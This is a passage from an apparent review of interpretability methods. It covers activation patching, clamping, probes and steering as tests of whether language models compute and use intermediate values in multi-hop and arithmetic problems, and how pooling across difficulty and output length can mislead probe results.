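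The main experiment clamped the country after layers 8, 12 and 16. Clamping it at the city's token changed 79% of the answers to the other capital, while replacing the whole state there changed 85%. Replacing random directions, or only the traces of the city's name, changed none. At the prompt's last token, neither clamping the country nor replacing the whole state changed any answers.

Merin also took hidden states from prompts about a person's country of birth and inserted them at the city's token. The model then gave the capital of the person's country in 52% of cases with the clamp and 76% with the whole state. Later layers can evidently use a country that the model reached by a different route, as one would expect of a general intermediate value.

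The model probably recalls both steps, since it has to know that Lyon is in France and that the capital of France is Paris. A model can therefore form and use an intermediate value while taking each step from memory. The country was also much easier to isolate than a digit. Removing the traces of the city's name left 99% of the country's directions intact, so the result doesn't show that the clamp can detect weaker values.

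### The unwritten total in Ouro-1.4B

The signal for x + y was much weaker in Merin's tests on the sticker problems. Merin replaced directions just before the last digit of the answer, after the third of Ouro's four passes through its layers. Replacing the directions for the answer changed the written digit as predicted in 90% of pairs, while replacing those for x + y did so in 1.7%. But the model had largely formed its answer by then, and that answer could have overridden a change to x + y.

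A second experiment therefore clamped the value at the end of each of the first three passes. This changed the written digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's directions. By the original rule, x + y counted as unused, because clamping x − y had at least as large an effect. Later tests on the small transformers showed that this was a poor comparison, since clamping their equivalent of x − y could change the answer about as often as clamping a value they used. A comparison with random directions alone leaves it unclear whether the model uses x + y.

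Heavy use of x + y at this position is still unlikely, given the 4% figure. In the small transformers, Merin degraded the data used to find the directions until the signal was as faint as in Ouro, and the clamp still changed 44–98% of the answers. But degrading the data made the value harder to measure and did not change how strongly the models encoded it. Clamping a value that a model itself encodes weakly could have a different effect.

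Merin also looked for a running total at the end of the sentence that gives y. Replacing the whole state at all the tokens after y in that sentence changed the answer in only 0.1% of pairs, while replacing it at y's own token changed the answer in 91%. The model was reading y from that token, so there is no sign that it had stored a total at the end of the sentence for later use.

### The two-step arithmetic problem again

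Kudo and colleagues used patching as well as probes to argue that models work out sub-answers only as they write the chain of thought. Patching the question's hidden states barely affected the chain. Merin re-tested the claim on the two-step problem with Qwen2.5-7B.

In runs with the full chain of thought, Merin replaced the whole state from layer 12 on, at either the end of b's equation or the last token of the question. In 40 pairs, this never changed the value the model wrote for b. The chain repeats b's equation before solving it, so the model can work from its own text. But the experiment was not pre-registered, and 0 changes in 40 pairs is compatible with a true rate of change of up to 9%.

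In a shorter format, the model wrote only "b = 5, a = 6" and had to take the digits from the question. Replacing the state at the end of b's equation now changed the written b in 96% of pairs, and so did replacing only the directions of the copied digit. Clamping b's directions changed it in 30% of pairs, but in only 2% after Merin removed the copied digit's directions from the clamp. Nearly all of the apparent effect of b therefore came from the copied digit, so the 30% is weak evidence that the model had already computed b.

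Direct answers are a harder case because the model has to solve the problem without writing b. The ordinary clamp was little help here. After Merin removed the directions of the copied digit and of the answer, only 35–54% of b's directions remained, and the clamp had not reliably detected values in that range in the small transformers.

Two further experiments avoided this difficulty by replacing whole states. They covered the five tokens between b's equation and the token just before the answer digit: the semicolon, the letter in the question, the question mark, and the letter and equals sign that begin the answer. Merin patched all five after every layer but the last. If the model computed b at the end of b's equation and passed it on through any of these tokens, the patch should change the answer.

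In the first experiment, the two problems had the same answer but different values of b and k. For example, "a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1" and "a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2" both give 6. If the patch carries b = 5 from the second problem into the first, the model should add it to the first problem's 2 and answer 7, which is wrong for both problems. In the second experiment, the problems had the same k but different answers, so the patched model should give the second problem's answer. Each experiment used 1,000 pairs that differed only in d1 within b's equation and 1,000 that differed only in d2. The model had answered both problems in every pair correctly.

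| State replaced | Same answers: d1 differs | Same answers: d2 differs | Different answers: d1 differs | Different answers: d2 differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five tokens between | 0.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| The token of the differing digit | 90% | 88% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| The equals sign alone | – | – | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| The other four tokens | – | – | 1.1% | 2.0% |

The first experiment is good evidence that the model did not pass on b alone through these tokens. But it could not detect a finished answer, because both problems had the same answer. For the same reason, it would miss b if the model carried it together with k.

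The second experiment, which can detect a finished answer, gave about 8%, clearly above zero but below the 10% threshold that Merin had set in advance for concluding that the tokens held the value. The state at these tokens could have contained a partly formed answer, b together with k, or just copies of the digits. Most of the effect came from the equals sign, directly before the answer. If that token counts as part of the model's output, the result fits Kudo and colleagues' conclusion, but Merin had planned to count it as part of the input.

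A standard probe read b at the last token of the question with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. But replacing the whole state at that token almost never changed the answer, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the model used the value there.

The model seems to have determined its answer mostly in the late layers. In the same-answer pairs, replacing the state at the differing digit's token after layer 22 of 28 still produced the predicted answer in 70% of pairs for d1 and 40% for d2, but replacing it after layer 23 did so in only 2% and 1%. By then, in the pairs with different answers, the token just before the answer digit already determined the answer in 76–95% of cases. This timing fits a late calculation, but as Merin points out, it also fits a memorised table of answers for each combination of k, d1 and d2.

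The re-test used only one of Kudo and colleagues' nine models and one of their five kinds of problem. The last two experiments used only single digits with d2 no larger than d1 and d1 + d2 no larger than 7. Merin examined the equals sign separately only after seeing the 8% result, so that finding needs confirmation. Selecting correctly answered problems may also have affected the results, because it leaves the least evidence about the cases the model found hardest. In a related set of direct-answer problems, the model solved 76% overall but only 38% of those in which both equations subtract.

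### Steering along readable directions

Other studies use steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states instead of replacing one value with another. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, steered six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using eight copies of each that the developers had saved at different points in training. Probes could read the target variables almost perfectly from the earliest copy, saved at training step 1,000, onwards. But steering along the probe's direction had a negligible effect in 43 of the 48 copies.

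The only isolated positive result, in the largest model at step 8,000, was 2.49 standard errors above zero. Among 48 independent tests, chance alone would produce a result at least this far from zero about 0.6 times on average. So Xun's data give little reason to think that these models used the probe's directions. The models might still have used the same variables in other directions, because the direction that best separates two groups of hidden states may not be the one that later layers respond to.

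*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports a similar mismatch in models trained to process strings of balanced brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, the distances between brackets and which open bracket had to be closed next, but interventions showed that these signals differed in their causal roles.

A September 2026 study reported that models' hidden states encoded whether an argument was valid, while their answers stayed near chance. If so, a model can contain the information that a question asks for and still fail to use it. However, such poor accuracy is not typical of this task. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models judged validity correctly 81–91% of the time without a chain of thought.

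That study also found that validity and plausibility had similar directions in the hidden states. Steering with the plausibility direction biased the models' judgements of validity, and vice versa. Models whose two directions were closer tended to confuse the concepts more. This is good evidence that the directions affect the answers, but it also means that an edit meant to change only validity may partly change plausibility.

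An accurate probe can still mix the value it is meant to read with a correlated one. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained probes to read a reviewer's opinion of the service from Qwen2.5-7B, using restaurant reviews in which opinions of the food and the service usually agreed. Some probes with equivalent accuracy responded very differently when only the comments on the food changed. Their "service" scores moved by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Training on reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated removed most of the systematic effect. Klein did not test whether the model uses what the probes measure, but a clamp built from directions of this kind would change food and service together.

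### A used value built from many rules

A successful clamp tests only the steps after the intermediate value. If replacing b = 5 with b = 3 changes the answer from 6 to 4, the model uses b in the second step. The model could have obtained b by adding, by recalling it from memory, or by applying a collection of narrow rules.

Othello-GPT, a well-known example, is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. It is never given the board itself. Linear probes on its hidden states still accurately classify each of the 64 squares as empty, holding a piece of the player to move, or holding an opponent's piece. Editing the hidden states until the probes show a different board also changes the predicted moves to ones that are legal on the new board, so the model uses the board state to make its predictions.

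An interim analysis from 2024 suggested that the model works out the board by combining many local rules. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player to move, and later layers then correct the error. The researchers also studied how the model chooses moves, and found 610 neurons that detect groups of board patterns that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three layers covered about three quarters of the 1,036 relevant patterns.

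Most of these neurons had small effects on their own. Disabling one in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average. Small effects are expected if many rules overlap, but they are weak evidence about the role of any single neuron. The researchers' best guess was that the model uses a bag of heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

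According to a reply to the analysis, a model like this may not be able to use a much tidier method. A person would update the board after each move, but the model can't build on its finished boards from earlier moves because they become available only in layers too late for the new calculation. Its eight layers are also far too few to replay up to 60 moves one at a time. Othello-GPT may therefore rely on local rules because of its design, and language models need not solve other tasks in the same way.

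Nikankin and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about arithmetic in 2024, but later work has found more regular structure. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that several models represent numbers on a helix and add them by combining rotations, much as one adds hours on a clock. Many narrow rules working together could also produce this representation.

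Patching could help separate these possibilities in the running example. One experiment would insert b = 5 from a problem with 9 − 4 into a problem with 2 + 3. If later layers treat both as the same value, the answer should stay the same. In a similar check in Merin's two-hop test, swapping in another city from the same country left the answer unchanged 99% of the time.

Another experiment would be to disable small groups of neurons that contribute to b and test all eleven expressions for each value. If the model relies on narrow rules, some expressions should fail while others with the same b still work. If it uses a shared procedure, damage to that procedure should affect all eleven.

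## Probes compared across easy and hard items

A model that uses b on easy problems may not compute it at all on hard ones. Accuracy alone can't show whether the model has changed methods or is following the same procedure and making more errors on longer problems, but running the same probe at every difficulty level might. If the model follows the procedure and fails at the third step, the results of the first two steps should still be readable, whereas a model that has switched to a shortcut may not have computed them.

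### Predictions by layer and stratum

The table shows what probes should find at the last token before a direct answer, for an easy problem, one where number-stringing fails, and one with an extra step. Under every mechanism, probes should find at most copies of the digits in the early layers.

| Mechanism | Problem | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General procedure | a = 5 + b, b = 1 + 2 | b = 3 | a = 8 |
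| | a = 5 − b, b = 1 + 2 | b = 3 | a = 2 |
| | c = a − 4, a = 5 + b, b = 1 + 2 | b = 3, then a = 8 | c = 4, deeper than the two-step answers |
| Stringing the numbers together | a = 5 + b, b = 1 + 2 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 8 |
| | a = 5 − b, b = 1 + 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 6 (wrong) |
| | c = a − 4, a = 5 + b, b = 1 + 2 | −4 + 5 + 1 = 2 | 4 |
| Bag of heuristics | All three | Rough features, such as the range of b | The answer, if enough rules apply |
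| Recall | All three | Nothing further | The answer, if the problem was in the training text |

If the model follows the procedure, each dependent step moves the answer to a later layer. If b becomes readable at layer 12 and every further step takes four layers, a 28-layer model can complete five steps. On a six-step problem, probes should still be able to read the first five values but not the answer.

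If a model uses b to compute its answer, it should also be wrong more often when it hasn't formed the right b. Suppose it forms the right b on 70% of hard problems, then answers 95% of those correctly and 10% of the rest. A perfect probe would show that gap of 85 percentage points. A probe that misclassifies a random 10% of problems would still show accuracies of about 91% and 28%. If the model ignored b, the gap would disappear, unless something else made both b harder to form and the answer harder to get.

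A probe can recover b even if the model took a shortcut and never computed it. On additions, b equals a − k, so a probe trained only on additions can learn to subtract k from the answer. For a = 5 − b, b = 1 + 2, a model that strings the numbers together gets 5 − 1 + 2 = 6, and the probe would give 6 − 5 = 1 instead of 3. A probe trained on congruent items should therefore fail on incongruent ones if the model relies on the shortcut.

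But the same probe can also fail on a model that follows the procedure. In the late layers, that model's hidden state contains the correct answer, 2, and subtracting 5 gives −3. The transfer test is therefore informative only in layers where b is readable but the answer is not yet. Successful transfer counts as evidence only above the copy ceiling, because a probe that adds copied digits will transfer regardless of what the model does.

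Researchers can also probe for the shortcut's result. On incongruent items, a probe should find 6 if the model uses number-stringing and 2 if it follows the procedure, so probing for both totals gives an equal chance of detecting either mechanism.

### Whether longer problems use more layers

Results from large pretrained models give little support to the prediction about depth. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts examined the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families and found no evidence that the models used more depth to combine partial results on questions with more hops. Layers in the second half of the network also contributed much less than those in the first half.

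This is evidence against a step-by-step procedure across the layers, at least on those questions. A model might instead have recalled some combinations of facts whole, which needs no extra layers.

A procedure also doesn't have to take its steps in sequence. Li, Guo and Andreas showed this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), with models that had to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps. One method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. Sixteen swaps take four rounds, and doubling the number of swaps adds one more. A probe that looked for the order after each swap could miss this calculation.

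Some of the models learned to use only the paired method. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used the paired method to narrow down the rest. The probe curves differ between the two groups, and in the second group probes can detect whether the number is odd or even in early layers, well before they can detect the full order. The models that used only the paired method also tended to generalise better. The two measurements are more convincing together because a model can encode whether the number is odd or even without using that information, and many things affect generalisation.

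### Plans for longer word problems

An older experiment compared probes across difficulty levels in models that write out their steps. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on generated word problems, such as working out how many backpacks a school has from jumbled statements about its classrooms. All arithmetic was modulo 23. Medium problems took up to 15 operations in training and up to 23 in testing, while hard problems took up to 21 in training and up to 32 in testing. No solution template appeared in both training and testing.

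The models almost never computed a quantity that the answer didn't need. That requires some kind of plan, so Ye and colleagues probed for one at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They appended the name of the quantity they were testing to the text, then trained a linear classifier on the last layer together with a small adjustment to the input embeddings. They ran the same probes on a randomly initialised network for comparison.

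| Medium problems | 15 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Question after the statements | 99.8% | 94.7% |
| Question before the statements | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The probes' accuracy at detecting whether a quantity is necessary stays high on problems longer than any in training, as expected if the model uses a general procedure. Accuracy declines more with length when the question comes last. A plausible reason is that the model then has only the question's few tokens to work out what the answer depends on, whereas a question at the start lets it do some of this while reading the problem. If so, longer problems need more token positions as well as more layers.

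Depth also mattered in these models, where a 16-layer network solved longer problems than a 4-layer one twice its size. This is consistent with Csordás, Manning and Potts, since a model can need depth to learn a task without using more layers on harder examples.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether probe errors coincide with the model's errors. They changed the quantity that some problems asked for, which made the model write unnecessary steps more often. On medium problems generated with 15 operations, the necessity probe classified 93% of all quantities correctly. For the unnecessary quantities that the model went on to compute, it was correct on only 105 of 332, or 32%, so many of these mistakes could be detected before the model began its solution.

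Wrong solutions showed a similar pattern. Probes that predicted which quantity was ready to compute next, or both ready and needed, were about 98–99% accurate overall, but between 40% and 77% accurate on the first wrong quantity in a solution.

This second result is weaker evidence of a faulty plan. The probe reads the hidden state just before the model names its next quantity, and in a correct solution that quantity is always ready. The probe could therefore learn to detect which quantity the model is about to name and label it ready, and would then necessarily fail on wrong steps. The overall figure also covers all quantities, while the lower one covers only those that were not ready or not needed. The necessity result avoids the first problem because its probe reads the state before the solution starts, but some quantities may be hard for both the model and the probe.

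### Values that disappear in longer problems

In a longer problem, an early value can vanish because the answer no longer depends on it. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found this in small models that reason through six vectors instead of written tokens before they answer. CODI, the method used to train these models, also teaches the same network to write out the steps, and pulls the hidden state just before the answer towards the one that the written steps produce.

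Each problem is a list of numbers. The first number is s1, and every later one updates the value:

s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1 (mod 50)

For the list 3, 4, 5, the intermediate value s2 is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The answer is 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which becomes 16.

On two-step problems, s2 was readable at all six vectors. To test whether the model used it, Liang and Pan swapped in the hidden state from another problem with the same last number but a different s2. The model then gave the other problem's answer in 90% of cases when the swap was at the marker before the vectors, 80% at the first vector, and 72% at the second, but under 1% at the fifth. The later copies of s2 may be spares that the model could still use. When the answer token could draw on only one vector, accuracy was 94% with the third and 47% with the fifth.

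Most training runs showed both intermediate values on three-step problems. On problems with four or more steps, probes and the logit lens could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate values, even when there were 31 steps. The model appears to stop using its procedure on hard problems.

Liang and Pan have another explanation, based on how much information each step erases. Multiplying by 25 modulo 50 gives 25 for every odd number and 0 for every even one, so afterward only whether the earlier value was odd can affect the answer. Of the 49 possible multipliers, only 20 keep all fifty values distinct, so the chance that none of the last three steps erases anything is about 7%. A model can therefore get many answers right from the last few steps and a rough summary of the rest.

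With a prime modulus such as 41, no multiplier erases information, so the answer depends on the whole list. In this case the late values could no longer be detected either. Accuracy on lists of up to 32 numbers was 9% with modulus 41 and 44% with modulus 50. A model trained to write out its steps scored 100% with both.

Accuracy for modulus 46 was only 17%, even though 46 is composite (2 × 23). Of its possible multipliers, only 23 erases the remainder modulo 23, so nearly all of the history still affects the answer. The low accuracy therefore fits the explanation better than it fits a simple split between prime and composite moduli.

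Liang and Pan found the same pattern without arithmetic, using chains of functions from a fixed set of eight random lookup tables over fifty states. In five-step chains, intermediate values were readable throughout when every table merged some states. When some tables were one-to-one, mainly the late values were readable, and when all tables were one-to-one, the values were no longer readable. Step count alone can't explain these differences, since it was the same in all three cases.

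A missing value is therefore evidence against a procedure only if the answer still depends on that value, as it always does in the running example.

In the prime results, missing values and wrong answers also occur together, but only when whole settings are compared. Liang and Pan trained their linear probes on correctly answered problems, so those probes can't show whether values were missing specifically from the problems the model got wrong. The logit lens results cover all the test problems but are given as averages.

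Whether probes can read intermediate steps can also depend on details of the network. On five-step problems, a three-layer transformer trained without any written or hidden chain of thought showed a clear sequence of intermediate values, but a five-layer version showed almost none. A single training run is therefore weak evidence of how a type of model handles problems of a given difficulty.

### Transfer from congruent to incongruent items

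A model that grades mathematics can take a shortcut by solving the problem itself and accepting any solution with the same answer. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built 1,001 items on which this shortcut fails because each solution has the right final answer but flawed reasoning. Some solutions are circular, some have shuffled steps, some lack an essential step, and some rely on a premise missing from the question.

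On congruent items, where the shortcut gives the right verdict, nine reasoning models accepted at least 90% of sound solutions with right answers and rejected at least 97% of flawed solutions with wrong answers. Accuracy on incongruent items, where the shortcut gives the wrong verdict, ranged from 25% for OpenAI's o1 to 83% for Claude Fable 5.

Part of this gap reflects a strict grading standard. A teacher might reasonably accept correct steps in an odd order, but the grading instructions included an example that marked such a solution down. People who graded an easier subset were right 75% of the time, but close to chance when a step was missing.

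Sun and colleagues probed GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, at the last token of the solution to predict whether the reasoning was valid. They trained the probe on sound solutions that the model accepted and flawed ones that it rejected. The probe was about 89% accurate at layer 18 on held-out cases of this kind, but its accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had accepted.

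The researchers conclude that a right answer corrupts the model's representation of invalid reasoning. But in the training cases the model's verdict always matches the true validity, so the probe may have learned to read an early form of the verdict. A probe that read only the verdict would get nearly all of the fooled cases wrong, while one that read only validity would get most of them right. The observed result lies between the two and could reflect a mixture of both signals.

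A probe trained on all three groups, fooled cases included, stayed near chance on the fooled cases. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the model's states for them are not linearly separable from those for valid reasoning. Their own results by type of flaw suggest otherwise for one type:

| Flaw (GPT-oss-20B) | Model's verdict correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% |
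| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% |

The model wrongly accepted about 77% of the shuffled solutions. Assuming that both columns describe comparable items, the probe must have been right on at least roughly 79% of these, even if it was right on every one that the model rejected. So the hidden states distinguished many shuffled solutions from sound ones even though the model accepted them, and an average over all the wrongly accepted cases hides this.

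Sun and colleagues also tested whether the answer affects the verdict. They made a copy of the solution with an answer that was one too high, then patched the hidden states at the copy's answer tokens into the original. In four open-weight models, this changed between 52% and 86% of verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect".

The patch is good evidence that the verdict depends on the answer. It doesn't establish that a right answer had kept the model from detecting the flaw, because a wrong answer is itself a good reason to reject a solution. In one example, the patched model rejected empty algebraic jargon only because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21.

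Researchers could train a better probe on cases where validity and the model's verdict are uncorrelated, including valid solutions that the model rejects. These are uncommon, so researchers might have to collect many more items or weight the four combinations of validity and verdict equally. They could then test the validity probe and a separate verdict probe on the same set of invalid solutions that the model accepts.

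### When the probe reads difficulty

Hidden states also contain information about how hard a question is. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) reported in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* that linear probes could predict human difficulty ratings with a rank correlation of about 0.88. Probes can therefore also partly predict anything that tends to change with difficulty, including whether the model will answer correctly, how many steps a solution takes and how long the output will be.

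A February 2026 study examined models' hidden states before they started writing and found that models encode how hard a question is for them, which is distinct from how hard it is for people. Strata balanced on human ratings can therefore still differ in difficulty for the model. Researchers can estimate that difficulty from the model's success rate over repeated attempts at each question.

For *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote 155 families of physics problems, each with four prompts that differ in one irrelevant detail. They used a computer algebra system to check that the detail could not affect the correct answer in any family. One family asks for the kinetic energy of a moving object and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Raising the area from 10 to 80 square metres didn't change Qwen2.5-7B's answer of 36 joules, but the probability it gave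 that answer fell by almost two thirds.

They called a family sensitive if the log probability of the right answer fell by at least 0.5, a drop of about 40% or more in the probability itself. Half of the 140 families they labelled for Qwen2.5-7B met this definition, and 23% did for Llama 3.1 8B.

A probe then used layer 18 hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict which families were sensitive. The scores below give the chance that each predictor ranks a sensitive family above a stable one, so guessing would score 0.5.

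| Predictor for Qwen2.5-7B | Score |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction | 0.727 |
| Sensitivity probe | 0.760 |
| Probe for whether the model will answer correctly | 0.766 |

A probe trained to predict correct answers did at least as well as the one trained to detect sensitivity, so the sensitivity probe might have been detecting only difficulty. To test this, Mishra and colleagues removed the part of the sensitivity probe's score that the correctness probe could explain, and the remainder still reached 0.738. Difficulty therefore probably isn't the whole explanation. There isn't clear evidence, however, that reading hidden states is better than measuring output uncertainty, because the difference of 0.033 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, which includes zero.

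Pooling different kinds of item also inflated a probe's score. A probe fixed in advance scored 0.820 on 15 new families, better than in the original set. Five of these families contained a distracting quantity in the same units as the answer, and ten stated one quantity in different units. Within the two groups, the probe scored only 0.667 and 0.688. Its outputs tended to be high for one group and low for the other, so part of its pooled score came from telling the groups apart. The groups are too small for a firm estimate of how well the probe works within them.

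The same thing can happen to a probe for b. If it scores 90% on two-step problems and 50% on five-step ones, a pooled accuracy of 70% describes neither group. If b is also usually small in one stratum, the probe can gain accuracy by detecting the stratum and predicting a value that is common there. In the two-step running example, b has the same distribution for additions and subtractions, so the probe can't gain accuracy this way by telling them apart, but adding a third equation can change the distribution.

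### Progress or difficulty

Pooling is especially misleading when a probe is meant to track progress through a solution. Suppose half of the problems take two steps and half take ten, and a probe predicts how many steps remain at a random point in each solution, counting the current one. The average number remaining is 1.5 for the short problems and 5.5 for the long ones. A probe that only distinguished short problems from long ones and predicted the average for each would explain 48% of the variance (a correlation of 0.70) while containing no information about progress.

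To check for this, researchers train a second probe, the question-only baseline, to predict the same quantity from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written any of the solution. In the example, this baseline would also reach a correlation of 0.70, so only a higher correlation from later states would be evidence that they encode progress. Adding an input-only baseline shows how much of the difficulty can be predicted from the wording.

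Comparing points within one problem is a stricter test than comparing across problems. Researchers check whether the probe predicts fewer remaining steps at the later of two points in the same solution. A probe that detects only the question's difficulty gives both points the same value, so it does no better than chance. But a probe that tracks only the number of tokens so far will order every pair correctly. To rule that out, researchers can compare two solutions to the same problem at the same token position, where one has completed more steps because it is less wordy.

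For a value such as b, minimal pairs serve the same purpose, because changing one digit usually barely changes a question's difficulty. Sorting errors by configuration helps test the other prediction, that missing values go with wrong answers. If accuracy is lower on problems with a wrong b, even among items with the same signs, order and number of steps, general difficulty is a less likely explanation.

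### Longer outputs

Hard problems usually produce longer chains of thought, and length alone can change measurements of how hidden states move. One such measure is straightness, the distance from the first state to the last divided by the total distance travelled. For a random walk with T steps of equal size, straightness is about 1/√T, which is 0.10 over 100 tokens and 0.05 over 400. A researcher could easily mistake that drop for evidence that the model reasons in a more roundabout way on hard problems.

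Reporting the best position in each stratum also favours longer outputs, because a probe has four times as many chances to succeed by luck in a 400-token solution as in a 100-token one. As with layers, researchers should choose the position using separate items.

Measuring at fixed percentages of the output doesn't fully solve the problem, because states at the same percentage can follow very different amounts of work. The 10% mark comes after 20 tokens in a 200-token chain of thought and after 200 tokens in a 2,000-token one. Sun and colleagues read the probe at ten evenly spaced points in each chain. For invalid solutions that the model judged valid, the probe's estimated probability of valid reasoning began near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict. This rise would also occur if the probe were reading the verdict as it formed.

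Matching on length means comparing only easy and hard problems whose outputs have a similar number of tokens. This makes the measurements comparable but can leave an unrepresentative sample. A hard problem with a short solution may be one that was easy for the model, or one where it stopped early and guessed. The unmatched results are therefore worth reporting too, along with the number of items discarded by matching and the accuracy on those that remain.

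A task generator allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can fix the format of the solution. If every step has the form "b = 5" and the same number of tokens, they can line up solutions by step and compare the hidden states just before each value. A five-step problem then has three more measurements than a two-step one, but the second step comes at the same position in both solutions.
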